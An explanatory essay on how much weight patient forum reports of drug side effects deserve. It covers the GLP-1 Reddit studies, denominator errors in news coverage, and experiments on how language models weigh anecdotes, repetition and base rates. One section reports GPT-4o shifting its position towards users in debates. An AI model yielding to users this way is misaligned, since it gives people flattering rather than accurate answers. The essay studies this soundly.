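Evidence from restarting a drug is scarce even in hospitals. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* examined 52 suspected reactions at an Ethiopian hospital. The outcome of restarting the drug was known in only ten cases. The reaction returned in four of them and did not return in the other six.

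Timing can also show that a drug didn't cause a symptom. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* explains that assessors using the WHO-UMC scale grade a causal link "unlikely" when the time between dose and event makes it improbable. If a poster's sleepless nights began a month before her first tablet, her account is enough to show that drug X didn't start them.

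### How large an effect has to be

Some effects are so large and fast that nobody needs a randomised trial to see them. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", so someone blocked the clear nostril while the mother blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out at once.

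Their argument compares the signal, which is the change after treatment, with the noise, which is how much the condition changes by itself. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds and then came out within one. They count the untreated removals as 0.5 instead of zero, to avoid dividing by zero:

rate ratio = (1 / 1) / (0.5 / 720) = 1,440

The same calculation works for slower treatments.

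| Treatment | Before | After | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's kiss for a stuck bead | No movement in two hours | Out within ten seconds | 1,440 |
| Laser for a port-wine birthmark | No change in ten years | Better within three months | 80 |
| Surgery for acid reflux | 95% had abnormal test results | 5% had abnormal results | About 20 |

Glasziou and colleagues suggest accepting an effect as real without a randomised trial if the rate ratio is above 10 and chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. They chose 10 because simulations suggest hidden differences between treated and untreated people would have to be implausibly large to create ratios beyond 5 to 10. They admit any threshold is a judgement. Observational studies of hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene misled doctors, but the ratios in those studies were only about 2.

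A report can meet one condition but not the other. One birthmark that improves after treatment easily meets the first, with a ratio of 80. But ten years contain 40 three-month periods, so the chance that an unrelated improvement would fall in the period after treatment is about 1 in 40, or 2.5%. One patient narrowly fails the second condition, but two with the same history would meet it.

Forum posts raise a further problem because the person posting may be one of a great many people who could have posted. Suppose people faint on one day in 10,000, whatever drug they take, and a million people start drug X. About 100 of them will faint on their first day by coincidence. Any of them could truthfully write that they had never fainted before, and a calculation based on that one person's history would pass both tests. Glasziou and colleagues recognised that doctors tend to report their successes,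 so they looked for a series of cases and found one in which the mother's kiss worked for 15 of 19 children.

The insomnia posts fall short of the threshold. The forum's 30% is ten times the 3% on placebo, but correcting for who posts lowers it to 12.5%, about four times the placebo rate. Sleep also varies from month to month without any drug. A poster whose urine turns blue a few hours after the first tablet has much better evidence that the drug is responsible, because urine almost never turns blue without an unusual cause.

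### Side effects of weight-loss drugs on Reddit

Even when no single report is decisive, many together can be a safety signal, a pattern that justifies investigating a possible harm but doesn't establish it. Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues looked for such patterns among people taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or weight loss in *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities* (*Nature Health*, 2026). Semaglutide is the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide the one in Mounjaro and Zepbound.

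They collected 410,198 posts from nine Reddit forums, dated from May 2019 to June 2025, that mentioned either drug. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out 172,679 posts, from 67,008 users, in which the writer reported taking one of the drugs. GPT-4.1-mini then listed the side effects in those posts and matched them to MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms, so that "threw up" and "vomited" would count as the same side effect.

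The researchers checked each step against 100 hand-labelled posts. The first model found 86% of the posts by people taking the drugs and correctly rejected 96% of the others. At those rates, about 5% of the posts it kept would have come from people who weren't taking either drug. The second model found 97% of the side effects, and 87% of those it listed were correct.

Of the 67,008 users, 29,172 described at least one side effect. Nausea was the most common, followed by fatigue, vomiting, constipation and diarrhoea. The researchers were more interested in two groups of complaints they considered new for these drugs. Reproductive symptoms, reported by 1,142 users, included bleeding between periods (266), heavy periods (261) and irregular cycles (211). Temperature complaints included chills (332), feeling cold (183), hot flushes (151) and fever (139).

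### One count, two percentages

The study's figure for nausea is 36.9%, because 10,764 of the 29,172 users who described any side effect reported it. Those 10,764 users are 16.1% of everyone identified as taking the drugs.

| Complaint | Users | Share of those describing a side effect | Share of all identified users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 10,764 | 36.9% | 16.1% |
| Fatigue | 4,870 | 16.7% | 7.3% |
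| Any psychiatric symptom | 3,756 | 12.9% | 5.6% |
| Any reproductive symptom | 1,142 | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Insomnia | 901 | 3.1% | 1.3% |

Neither column gives an incidence, which is the share of people who develop a problem over some period after starting the drug. Nobody asked these users whether they had nausea, so anyone who didn't mention it counts as a user without it.

A rough check suggests that the lower percentages can be too low. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn researchers are using AI and social media* reports that 40% to 70% of patients in clinical trials had stomach and bowel side effects. On Reddit, 19,185 users mentioned such side effects, or 28.6% of all identified users. The share among users who described any side effect, 65.8%, falls within the trials' range, but this is no reason to trust it, because the calculation leaves out everyone who mentioned no side effects.

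The figure for reproductive symptoms is also flawed because its denominator includes men. If half of the identified users were women, 1,142 would be 3.4% of them instead of 1.7%. Sehgal and colleagues note that the rate would be higher among women alone, but they don't give the number of women.

News reports often mixed up these groups. Nutrition Insight's *GLP-1 users reveal underreported side effects on social media* gives 36.9% as the share of people taking the drugs who reported nausea. It also gives 43.5% as the share with stomach and bowel problems, but that was the share with any side effect. Advisory Board's *Social media reveals new, overlooked GLP-1 side effects* (2026) reports that almost 4% of "users" had reproductive symptoms. Fox News gave the right group for reproductive symptoms but wrote that nearly 13% of users had psychiatric symptoms. CP24's *Thousands are sharing side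 effects of weight-loss drugs doctors may miss* (2026) made the same error about psychiatric symptoms.

The university's press release may have added to the confusion. Penn Engineering's *Penn Researchers Use AI to Surface Unreported GLP-1 Side Effects* (2026) in one place correctly describes the 4% as a share of users with side effects, but elsewhere quotes Sehgal calling it a share of "the Reddit users in our sample". A review on PREreview (2026), a site where researchers comment on preprints, criticizes the study's denominator but then also gives the reproductive figure as 3.8% of all users.

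A model that reads only the coverage will probably repeat these mistakes. It should find the two counts behind a percentage and give both, as in "10,764 of the 29,172 Reddit users who described a side effect mentioned nausea". If it can't find the denominator, leaving the percentage out is safer.

### How much the new complaints show

Rapid weight loss is an obvious alternative explanation for both new groups of complaints. Sehgal and colleagues note that weight changes can disturb periods in women with obesity, and the PREreview critique adds that people often feel cold when they eat much less. Whether the drug acted directly or through weight loss may matter little to a woman wondering why her cycle has changed, since the drug caused the change either way. It matters more if she is choosing between the drug and a strict diet, because the diet could also change her cycle.

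The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Suppose half of the users were women, and 5% of those women would have had an unusual period during that time even without the drugs. About 1,700 women would then have had something to report, more than the 1,142 users who reported reproductive symptoms of any kind. Both percentages are guesses, but without real ones, nobody can tell whether 1,142 is unusually high.

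Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, argued in Penn Engineering's release that finding well-known effects such as nausea "shows that the method is picking up a real signal". This is a fair check, but a partial one. The five most common stomach and bowel complaints on Reddit match the side effects that the drugs' labels list as more common than on placebo, which shows that the method finds real effects but not that it avoids false alarms. A fuller check would include symptoms that the drugs are known not to cause. Headache, which 1,784 users reported, comes close, because trials disagree on whether it is more common on the drugs than on placebo.

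People on these forums also read each other's posts, and the PREreview critique argues that a newcomer who has seen others complain of chills is more likely to notice her own and blame the drug. It also objects that the researchers examined dozens of symptoms, so a few were likely to stand out by chance. Its other objection is that nobody measured how accurately the second model recognised menstrual complaints in particular.

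There are also reasons to take the signal seriously. GLP-1 drugs are thought to act partly on the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that also helps control the menstrual cycle, so an effect on periods is plausible. Trials may have missed such an effect because researchers asked participants too little about their periods. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that researchers ask about fatigue and menstrual changes directly in future trials, which seems right. They also suggest that the findings could inform the drugs' labels, but label changes should wait for a study with a comparison group.

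A model asked about this could reasonably answer: "Some people taking these drugs have reported changes to their periods. Nobody has shown that the drugs cause them, and losing weight quickly can itself change periods." A user with heavy bleeding should still see a doctor, whatever the cause.

Reports can carry more weight when use of a drug is spreading faster than trials can study it. *Self-Reported Side Effects Among Reddit Users Taking Unapproved Retatrutide* (Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues, 2026) examined reports about a drug that people buy on the grey market. Of 13,589 Reddit users who reported taking it, 7,823 described at least one symptom. A trial that supplies a known dose can't show what happens to people who inject an uncertain one, so their posts may be the best available source of leads. But these figures don't show that 58% of people who take retatrutide have side effects.

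### Why AskGLP1 reports shares of posts

In *AskGLP1*, Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers questions about GLP-1 drugs from online posts and reviews. They started with nearly 8.5 million Reddit posts and used language models to extract side effects and reasons for taking the drugs. The finished database draws on 163,135 of those posts and 2,506 reviews from WebMD, a consumer health site.

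The system reports percentages as shares of posts, never as incidence or risk, and keeps Reddit and WebMD separate. It reports a difference between two groups only if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and it draws no conclusion from fewer than ten posts. Under these rules, it could state that nausea appears in 34.1% of Reddit posts that describe a side effect, but not that 34.1% of patients feel sick. Because Xue and colleagues collected no usernames, someone who posts about nausea ten times counts ten times, so even a comparison with the earlier study's 36.9% of users would be misleading.

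Nausea appeared in 38.3% of side-effect posts about semaglutide and 29.1% of those about tirzepatide, and the share was higher for semaglutide every year from 2022 to 2026. With so many posts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But trials that compared the two drugs directly found similar rates of nausea. The posts may differ because the people taking the drugs, their doses or their expectations differ.

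Two other comparisons support that reading. Wegovy and Ozempic both contain semaglutide, but fatigue appeared in 14.2% of posts about Wegovy and 10.7% of posts about Ozempic. The share of semaglutide posts mentioning nausea fell from 44.2% in 2022 to 36.0% in 2025, although the drug had not changed.

AskGLP1 also found that posts about tirzepatide mentioned feeling cold about three times as often as posts about semaglutide (1.6% versus 0.5%), and the difference lasted through all five years. Tirzepatide usually causes more weight loss, so this fits the idea that losing weight makes people feel cold. The support is weak, though, because the nausea gap lasted just as long and trials didn't confirm that gap. The WebMD reviews showed no clear difference in feeling cold.

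Xue and colleagues also compared the posts with the FDA's database. Fatigue appeared in 14.1% of the Reddit posts but 3.4% of the FDA's reports. Raised blood sugar, which people usually need a test to detect, appeared in 0.04% of the posts and 6.0% of the reports. A model should therefore read what patients write when looking for neglected symptoms, but rely more on medical reports when looking for pancreatitis.

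Even this system sometimes counted the wrong group. It made nine serious errors on 120 test questions, and in seven of them it had included too many or too few posts or terms. In one answer, it found 7 reviews instead of 337 because it had ignored the medical conditions that reviewers select in their profiles. The system did state what it had counted, so a careful reader could have noticed the mistakes.

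### Patient reports with a comparison group

Patients' own data can be stronger evidence when researchers add the controls that forum posts lack. A well-known example began in 2008, when Italian researchers reported from a small trial that lithium had greatly slowed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses people. None of the 16 patients on lithium died within 15 months, while nearly a third of the 28 others did. Many people with ALS then persuaded their doctors to prescribe lithium without waiting for more trials.

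Some people with ALS who took lithium belonged to PatientsLikeMe, a website where members record their treatments and regularly score how well they can walk, speak, swallow and breathe. Paul Wicks and colleagues at the company published an analysis of these records in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2011. They matched 149 members who took lithium with 447 who didn't, choosing people whose disease had been progressing in a similar way before the treatment began. They needed to match them because ALS advances at very different speeds, and a lithium group that happened to include many slow cases would have made the drug look effective.

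After 12 months, lithium had shown no effect on the progress of the disease. Randomised trials had similar results. North American researchers stopped a trial of 84 patients early because there was no sign that lithium helped, and in 2013 a British trial of 214 patients found no benefit.

The members knew whether they were taking lithium, and most presumably hoped it would work. That hope would tend to make their scores too favourable, so finding no benefit is more convincing than finding a modest one would have been. Hope or a hidden difference between the groups could have explained a modest benefit, which would have fallen well short of the ratio of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues propose.

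The records were useful because members scored themselves on the same scale whether or not lithium seemed to be helping, and the site had records from people who hadn't taken it. A Reddit thread has neither advantage. A similar study of GLP-1 drugs could ask women to record their periods before and after starting treatment, and compare their records with those of women who lost as much weight by dieting.

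### A rule for using reports

A model should first identify the claim the reports would support. If the claim is only that people do something, reports can be enough. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes patients on an addiction medicine who needed smaller doses than they could get by cutting up pills. They advised each other on Reddit to crush the pills, dissolve them in water and take a few drops. A doctor found the posts, and medical guidelines later adopted a version of the technique. The posts established that patients were doing this, though not that it was safe.

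| Claim | What reports can do | Example for drug X |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary event happened to someone | Establish it, unless there is reason to suspect a fake | A poster slept badly in her second week |
| People use the drug in a certain way | Establish it | Some people take the tablet in the morning |
| The drug caused this case | Establish it with physical proof, a blind restart or a very large and rapid effect that is almost unknown otherwise | An ulcer formed where the tablet rested |
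| The drug may have an unknown side effect | Flag it for study | Unconnected posters say water tastes of pennies |
| One drug causes more of a symptom than another | Flag it for study | Posts about drug X mention insomnia more than posts about drug Y |
| A certain share of people get the symptom | Nothing alone, without knowing who posts | 60 of 200 posters report insomnia |
| The drug never causes the symptom | Nothing | No poster mentions a seizure |

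Reports should outweigh a base rate in the first three rows if they meet the conditions given there. In the next two, they can justify a warning or a new study even if a trial found nothing, especially if the investigators never asked about the symptom. In the last two rows, a model needs a count of people who took the drug, including those who had nothing to report.

A post can support the claim that something happened without showing how often it happens or why. If several strangers write that water tasted metallic after they started drug X, a model could tell a user who has noticed the same thing: "Other people taking drug X have described this. I found no study that measured it, so I can't tell you how common it is or whether the drug causes it."

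## Whether models over-weight personal reports

A model over-weights personal reports when they move its answer further than the evidence justifies. For drug X, the trial and the corrected forum posts together put the rate of insomnia at 5.7%. A model that read both and answered 15% would be giving the posts too much weight, while one that ignored the posts and answered the trial's 5% would be making a small error in the other direction. Researchers have tested parts of this behaviour separately, mostly on open models or models from 2024 and 2025, and the results are mixed.

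### How stories affect people

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the human habit of generalising from a striking case even after learning that it is unusual. In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a magazine article about a woman who had been on welfare for many years. Some also saw statistics suggesting that stays as long as hers were normal, while others saw statistics suggesting that most people left welfare much sooner. Both groups viewed welfare recipients more harshly than people who had not read the article, and the statistics made little difference.

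In a second experiment, people watched an interview with a man they believed to be a prison guard, who came across as either humane or cruel. They then judged guards in general to be more like him, even when the researchers had told them he was not typical. A model would make the same mistake if it had the trial's 5% figure but, after reading one woman's account of her insomnia that spring, warned the user to expect the same.

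It is less clear that vividness causes this. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little evidence that presenting the same information more vividly makes it more persuasive. Concrete language and pictures usually made no difference. Case histories did often outweigh statistics, but they differ in more than vividness. For example, a case history can suggest how one event led to another. On this view, the post about lying awake before a daughter's wedding sways readers mainly because it is about a person, and deleting the wedding would not reduce its influence much.

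A 2020 meta-analysis of 61 studies by Traci Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes influenced people more than statistics did when a threat was severe, when the issue concerned health, or when the decision affected the person making it. All three conditions apply to someone asking whether a new medicine could give them seizures. Statistics had more influence when people were less emotionally involved. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of the ways news writing can mislead, cites the meta-analysis for the finding that anecdotes shape opinions more than statistics do when a topic is emotional.

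A model could over-weight personal reports by imitating people who worry about their health, even though it has no health of its own to worry about. Or it could have learned from textbooks and medical journals to distrust anecdotes.

### Official sources against individuals

Several experiments suggest that models give less weight to individuals than to institutions. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each model received two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two plausible versions.

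The researchers first recorded how likely a model was to choose each table when neither named a source. They then added sources and measured the change. If a model's probability of choosing table A rose from 50% to 70% once table A came from a government agency and table B from a social media user, its preference for the agency would be 20 percentage points. Every person and place was invented, so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each pair of tables also appeared in both orders, since some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

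Across the 13 models, government agencies ranked highest, newspapers came next, and named individuals and social media users ranked lowest. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred social media accounts with more followers to accounts with fewer.

This ranking makes sense for dates of birth, for which a civil registry is a good source. It would also work reasonably well for the frequency of a side effect, where a drug regulator has better data than a poster. But it would be wrong for how the poster slept, which she experienced directly. Schuster and colleagues didn't test claims of that kind, so their results don't show whether models make this exception.

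Asking a model how it weighs sources is also unreliable. The researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them conflicting tables. Across 195 comparisons, the stated preference was usually stronger than the preference shown in the model's choices, and in 38 it was significantly in the opposite direction. A model could therefore report giving little weight to anonymous posts and still rely on them in its answers.

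Omar and colleagues (2026), writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found a similar pattern in medical text. They gave 20 models false medical claims in different kinds of document. The models accepted about 47% of the false claims in hospital discharge notes and about 9% of those in social media posts.

The type of document probably explains only part of that gap. The discharge notes were real except for one false recommendation that the researchers had added to each, while the posts contained health myths from Reddit. A model may recognise a common myth wherever it appears, but an invented instruction in an otherwise accurate note is harder to spot. A low rate of accepting false posts is also weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that rejected every post, true or false, would score 0%.

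Still, both studies suggest that a model will seldom favor a single forum post over an official-looking document. The greater danger in these results is that a model accepts an error because it appears in a medical record.

### When a copy counts as a witness

The models' preference for institutions was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways. For each, they measured how much further the models moved towards the users' version than when only one user was set against the agency.

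| What the model saw from social media | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.90 |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.04 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 |

In the first two arrangements, all 13 models ended up preferring the social media version. In the third, they stayed with the government agency.

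Printing one user's table twice should have no effect, just as the copied post about swollen lips had none. A second user who agrees with the first should matter more, provided the two are independent. But repeating the text moved the models by about 30 points, while adding a second user moved them by only about 4 to 6, depending on whether the text was also repeated.

So the same models can under-weight a second, independent report and over-weight a copy of the first. This matters for the forum because copies are common there. People quote earlier posts in their replies, and other sites republish threads, so a search tool can return one woman's account of her insomnia as five separate passages.

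Warning the models helped only a little. The researchers told them to assess the credibility of each source and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This strengthened the preference for the government agency, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better: the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also told it to consider credibility. In a comparison between a government agency and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 73% of its original preference for the agency.

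Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates before the model reads them is hard with real documents, because copies are rarely word for word, and that it would be wrong to ignore who wrote them. If two strangers independently report that water tastes of pennies on drug X, deleting one report as a duplicate throws away good evidence.

All 13 models answered without first reasoning step by step. Newer models that reason before answering might notice that two tables are identical, but this experiment doesn't show whether they would.

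### More posts, better impression

The amount of material can also affect a model's judgement when none of it is copied. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, a list of good and bad deeds by members of two animal communities. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of the deeds were good in both. The models then chose a teammate from one of the communities.

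On average, the models chose the smaller community 15% of the time, compared with 46% for 100 people who did the same task. GPT-5.2 chose it 12% of the time. In a similar task about investing in two companies, the models chose the company with fewer reports 31% of the time, compared with 40% for people. GPT-5.2 chose it 43% of the time, which is close to an even split.

Some preference for the larger community is defensible. A reader who starts out thinking that any share of good deeds is equally likely should expect 67.9% (19/28) of a community's future deeds to be good after seeing 18 good deeds out of 26, and 66.7% (10/15) after seeing 9 out of 13. The larger community is therefore a slightly better bet. A model that always acts on the better bet would never choose the smaller one, so the 15% doesn't prove that the models estimated a large difference between the communities.

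A follow-up test avoids this problem. The researchers changed the larger community's record to 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, which made it worse than the smaller community's 9 and 4. The same calculation gives 65.4% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller, so the smaller is now the better choice. GPT-4o chose the smaller community only 22% of the time, and GPT-5.2 only 31%. Four models were tested on both tasks, and in seven of the eight results the model favoured the group with more reports and a worse record.

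The models could use proportions when the groups were the same size. When both communities had 13 deeds, with 9 good ones in one and 7 in the other, GPT-5.2 chose the better community 71% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step also helped. In the original task, it raised how often they chose the smaller community, on average, from 15% to about 26%.

The same error could affect a user comparing two drugs. If drug X has 200 posts and a newer rival has 40, a model may rate drug X higher even when the rival's posts are more favourable. Most of the deeds in the experiment were good, and the community with more deeds made the better impression. On a forum where most posts are complaints, the drug with more posts might instead look worse, but Mai and colleagues didn't test a list with mostly bad deeds.

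### Personal stories in arguments

Conversation adds a different pressure, because the person telling the story is also the person the model is helping. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate topics such as compulsory community service with GPT-4o, and instructed it to argue against each person's view. By the end, GPT-4o's position had moved an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, or 1.5 points if it had information about the person's background. People's opinions moved by about 0.9 points in both groups, hardly more than the 0.7 points among people who had only read an argument.

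One participant wrote that they had started volunteering only because their school required it, but had then fallen in love with it. GPT-4o replied that the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion, and moved towards the participant's position. The story is good evidence that this happened to one student, but little evidence of how the requirement affects students in general, including those who resented it.

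According to the abstract, exchanges with personal stories were the most likely to change the stance of either side. The detailed results don't support this for the model. GPT-4o shifted after 40% of messages containing a personal story, 40% of those with an emotional appeal and 41% of those with a logical argument. If it shifted after about 40% of messages whatever they contained, the stories may have added nothing. Participants also chose their own tactics, often using several at once, and the software that labelled the tactics was right only about 73% of the time. The study is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4o yields to users than that personal stories make it more likely to do so.

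*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people on the same arguments. The researchers paired 3,016 replies that had changed the original poster's mind with 3,016 that had not, all from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5, played the part of the original poster and judged whether each reply changed their view. Every model agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than chance, though GPT-5.5 did best.

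Replies that relied on emotion alone had persuaded 42% of the real posters, but they persuaded the models only 24% of the time on average. There were only about 60 such replies (1% of the total), so the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%, which is still above the models' average.

That seems to show that models under-weight personal stories, but the researchers counted personal experience as an appeal to credibility, along with professional expertise and citations of authorities. Replies that combined credibility with emotion, as a heartfelt account of a bad reaction to a drug would, persuaded people 43% of the time and the models 49%. When a reply also included a logical argument, the figures were 57% and 66%. The models may therefore have given personal experience more weight than people did, but they may equally have been responding to the expertise and citations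 in the same category.

People are also a poor standard for how much weight emotion deserves. A model that responds less to emotion than people do may be closer to the right answer, as long as it still accounts for the facts in the emotional reply.

All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive when Chen and colleagues gave them the role of an outside observer predicting whether a reply would change the poster's view. The share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's judgements that wrongly rated a reply as persuasive fell from 38% to 9%. The same story could therefore influence a model more when a user tells it directly than when the model finds it on a forum. No experiment here compares those two situations, but a user who writes "this drug ruined my sleep, so it must do that to most people" is in the position where GPT-4o gave way most readily.

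### Reading patients' own words

A model has to understand a report before it can weigh it. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams in three versions. One version sounded like a doctor's notes. In the other two, a patient told the story, with details about work and money in one and about family and tradition in the other. A separate check confirmed that every original fact was still there. Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then chose an answer.

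Average accuracy was 63.5% on the doctor's version and 54.6% and 53.1% on the two patients' versions. Every model did worse when the patient was speaking, and the drop did not appear smaller for larger models.

In one case, eight of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the notes described the patient as having no hallucinations. When the patient instead said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", eight of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations, as if the patient had reported having them.

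In an error like this, the models apparently relied on what the patient said but misread it, which is different from giving it too little weight. On a forum, "this pill has me climbing the walls at night" could mean insomnia, anxiety or restlessness. A model that picks the wrong one will add a case to the wrong count, even if it weighs the total carefully.

Besides differing in voice, the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the doctor's and usually added details, such as a home remedy. The researchers had also generated them with a setting that makes a model's wording more varied. Accuracy fell by about as much for shorter retellings and those with few additions as it did for the others, so length and extra detail are unlikely explanations. But the researchers couldn't rule out the generation setting, and they describe the result as sensitivity to these particular retellings.

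Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap, mainly by making them do worse on the doctor's version. The gap shrank more when each model rewrote the patient's story as clinical notes and then answered from the notes. Among the 11 models that could do this, it fell from 9.8 points to 4.7. The rewriting also introduced errors. About a third of the rewritten patient stories gave a numerical age that the patient had never stated.

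### How models handle base rates

A model could also over-weight reports because it neglects base rates, as most people did in the taxicab problem. Evidence from older models conflicts. *CogBias* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, but Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that GPT-4 gave mostly rational answers to questions about beliefs. Accuracy rose quickly between generations. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

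Those ten questions are weaker evidence of how models use base rates than they appear to be. The one labelled "base rate neglect" is the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but a model can avoid it without using a base rate.

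More recently, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on problems much like the medical test that puzzled the Harvard doctors. In one set, a test detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the base rate is 1%, a positive result means an 8.3% chance of a real case. If it is 10%, the chance is 50%, and if it is 30%, the chance is 79.4%. A model that neglected the base rate would give about the same answer each time.

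In Jhang's later experiments, models that wrote out a short calculation made very few errors on such problems. More elaborate instructions could make their answers worse. Asking for several estimates with a weight for each raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. Jhang warns that the context in which the numbers appear can still affect a model whose arithmetic is nearly perfect.

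Recent models can apply Bayes's rule well when a problem gives the base rate and both error rates. A forum post gives neither error rate, so the model has to estimate how often someone would write such a post if it were false. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) shows what can happen when models make such estimates themselves.

In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Both models thought the man was more likely to be the doctor, with typical estimates of 73% and 67%. The models then read that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. In at least 99% of trials, they answered exactly 0% for nurses, whereas people usually estimated that a few nurses do.

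If a model estimates a 0% chance of seeing the evidence when a claim is false, the likelihood ratio becomes infinite and the evidence overrides any nonzero base rate. In the swollen-lips example, rounding the 1% chance of a false report down to zero would raise the probability that the man's story was true from 8.7% to 100%. Vitali and Banaji didn't test personal reports, but a model that made the same error with forum posts would over-weight them even if its arithmetic was correct.

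Their main finding is that the models judged a person who used base rates more harshly than people did. In a second experiment, the models worked through a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about "Person X", who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4o typically rated Person X's statement 2 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically rated it 1 for all four. People were also critical, but their typical ratings were 3 or 4.

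Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used base rates themselves. But the low ratings for accuracy are consistent with the models' earlier estimates. In the first experiment, both models estimated that nurses never perform surgery. If that is true, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are equally certain to be doctors, and Person X's statement is false. The models' lowest ratings for fairness are harder to defend, because Person X would be right if even a few nurses performed surgery and more doctors were men.

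The objection to Person X also seems to depend on stereotypes about gender. Nothing in the study suggests that a model would criticise someone for reasoning that insomnia is common, so a stranger's insomnia is probably unrelated to drug X. It might hesitate more if the base rate concerned a side effect that was more common in some ethnic groups, because a useful medical fact can then resemble a stereotype.

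### The untested combination

A short search found no experiment that gives a model both a vivid personal report and a stated base rate and varies the two independently. Hamill and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in 1980, pairing a memorable case with information about how typical it was. A version for models would show whether a moving post about insomnia shifts the answer more than a plain one, and whether the shift shrinks when the model also sees a base rate such as "20 of 400".

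*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test. It covered 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A simulated user told each model that a friend's cancer had improved or worsened after a treatment and that many similar testimonials were online. Half of the 30 treatments were standard and half were unproven alternatives. No message included a success rate.

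GPT-5-mini scored how well each model handled the testimonials, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.83 when the testimonials conflicted with the medical evidence, for example by praising an unproven remedy, and 0.61 when they agreed with it. The models seem to have been more careful with stories that led to the wrong conclusion. This helps protect patients, but a story about a friend who got worse on an unproven remedy is no better evidence than one about a friend who got better. A model that discounts only the second story is judging it by its conclusion. Elizabeth Fricker separates evidence about the speaker from evidence about the claim, and her distinction rules this out.

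The scores are rough, since GPT-5-mini's ratings matched those of human reviewers only moderately well. In the study's main result, responses were unsafe in 14.4% of conversations where the user's view conflicted with the evidence and 5.1% of those where it didn't. This result provides little evidence about how models treat testimonials, because in 105 of the 111 conversations with the most serious failures, the user's last message asked the model to write promotional text.

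Although there is no direct test, the other experiments give some idea of when over-weighting is likely. A model similar to the open models that Schuster and colleagues tested will probably favour one official figure over one forum post. People often favour the forum post when their own health is involved.

A search about drug X would usually return the trial as one line, "20 of 400", and the forum as dozens of separate posts, some quoting each other. Repetition and volume misled models most clearly in these experiments, so a model answering from such a search could well shift its estimate towards the forum's 30%. A user who adds their own story would make this more likely. The evidence for repetition comes only from open models that answered without reasoning, and volume affected GPT-5.2 strongly in one task and weakly in the other, so newer models may shift less.

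Models may also differ from each other. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), three Qwen models tended to use different rules for weighing a stated rate against new observations, and one usually relied on the observations alone. If a model did the same with drug X, it would ignore the trial's 5% once it had read enough posts.

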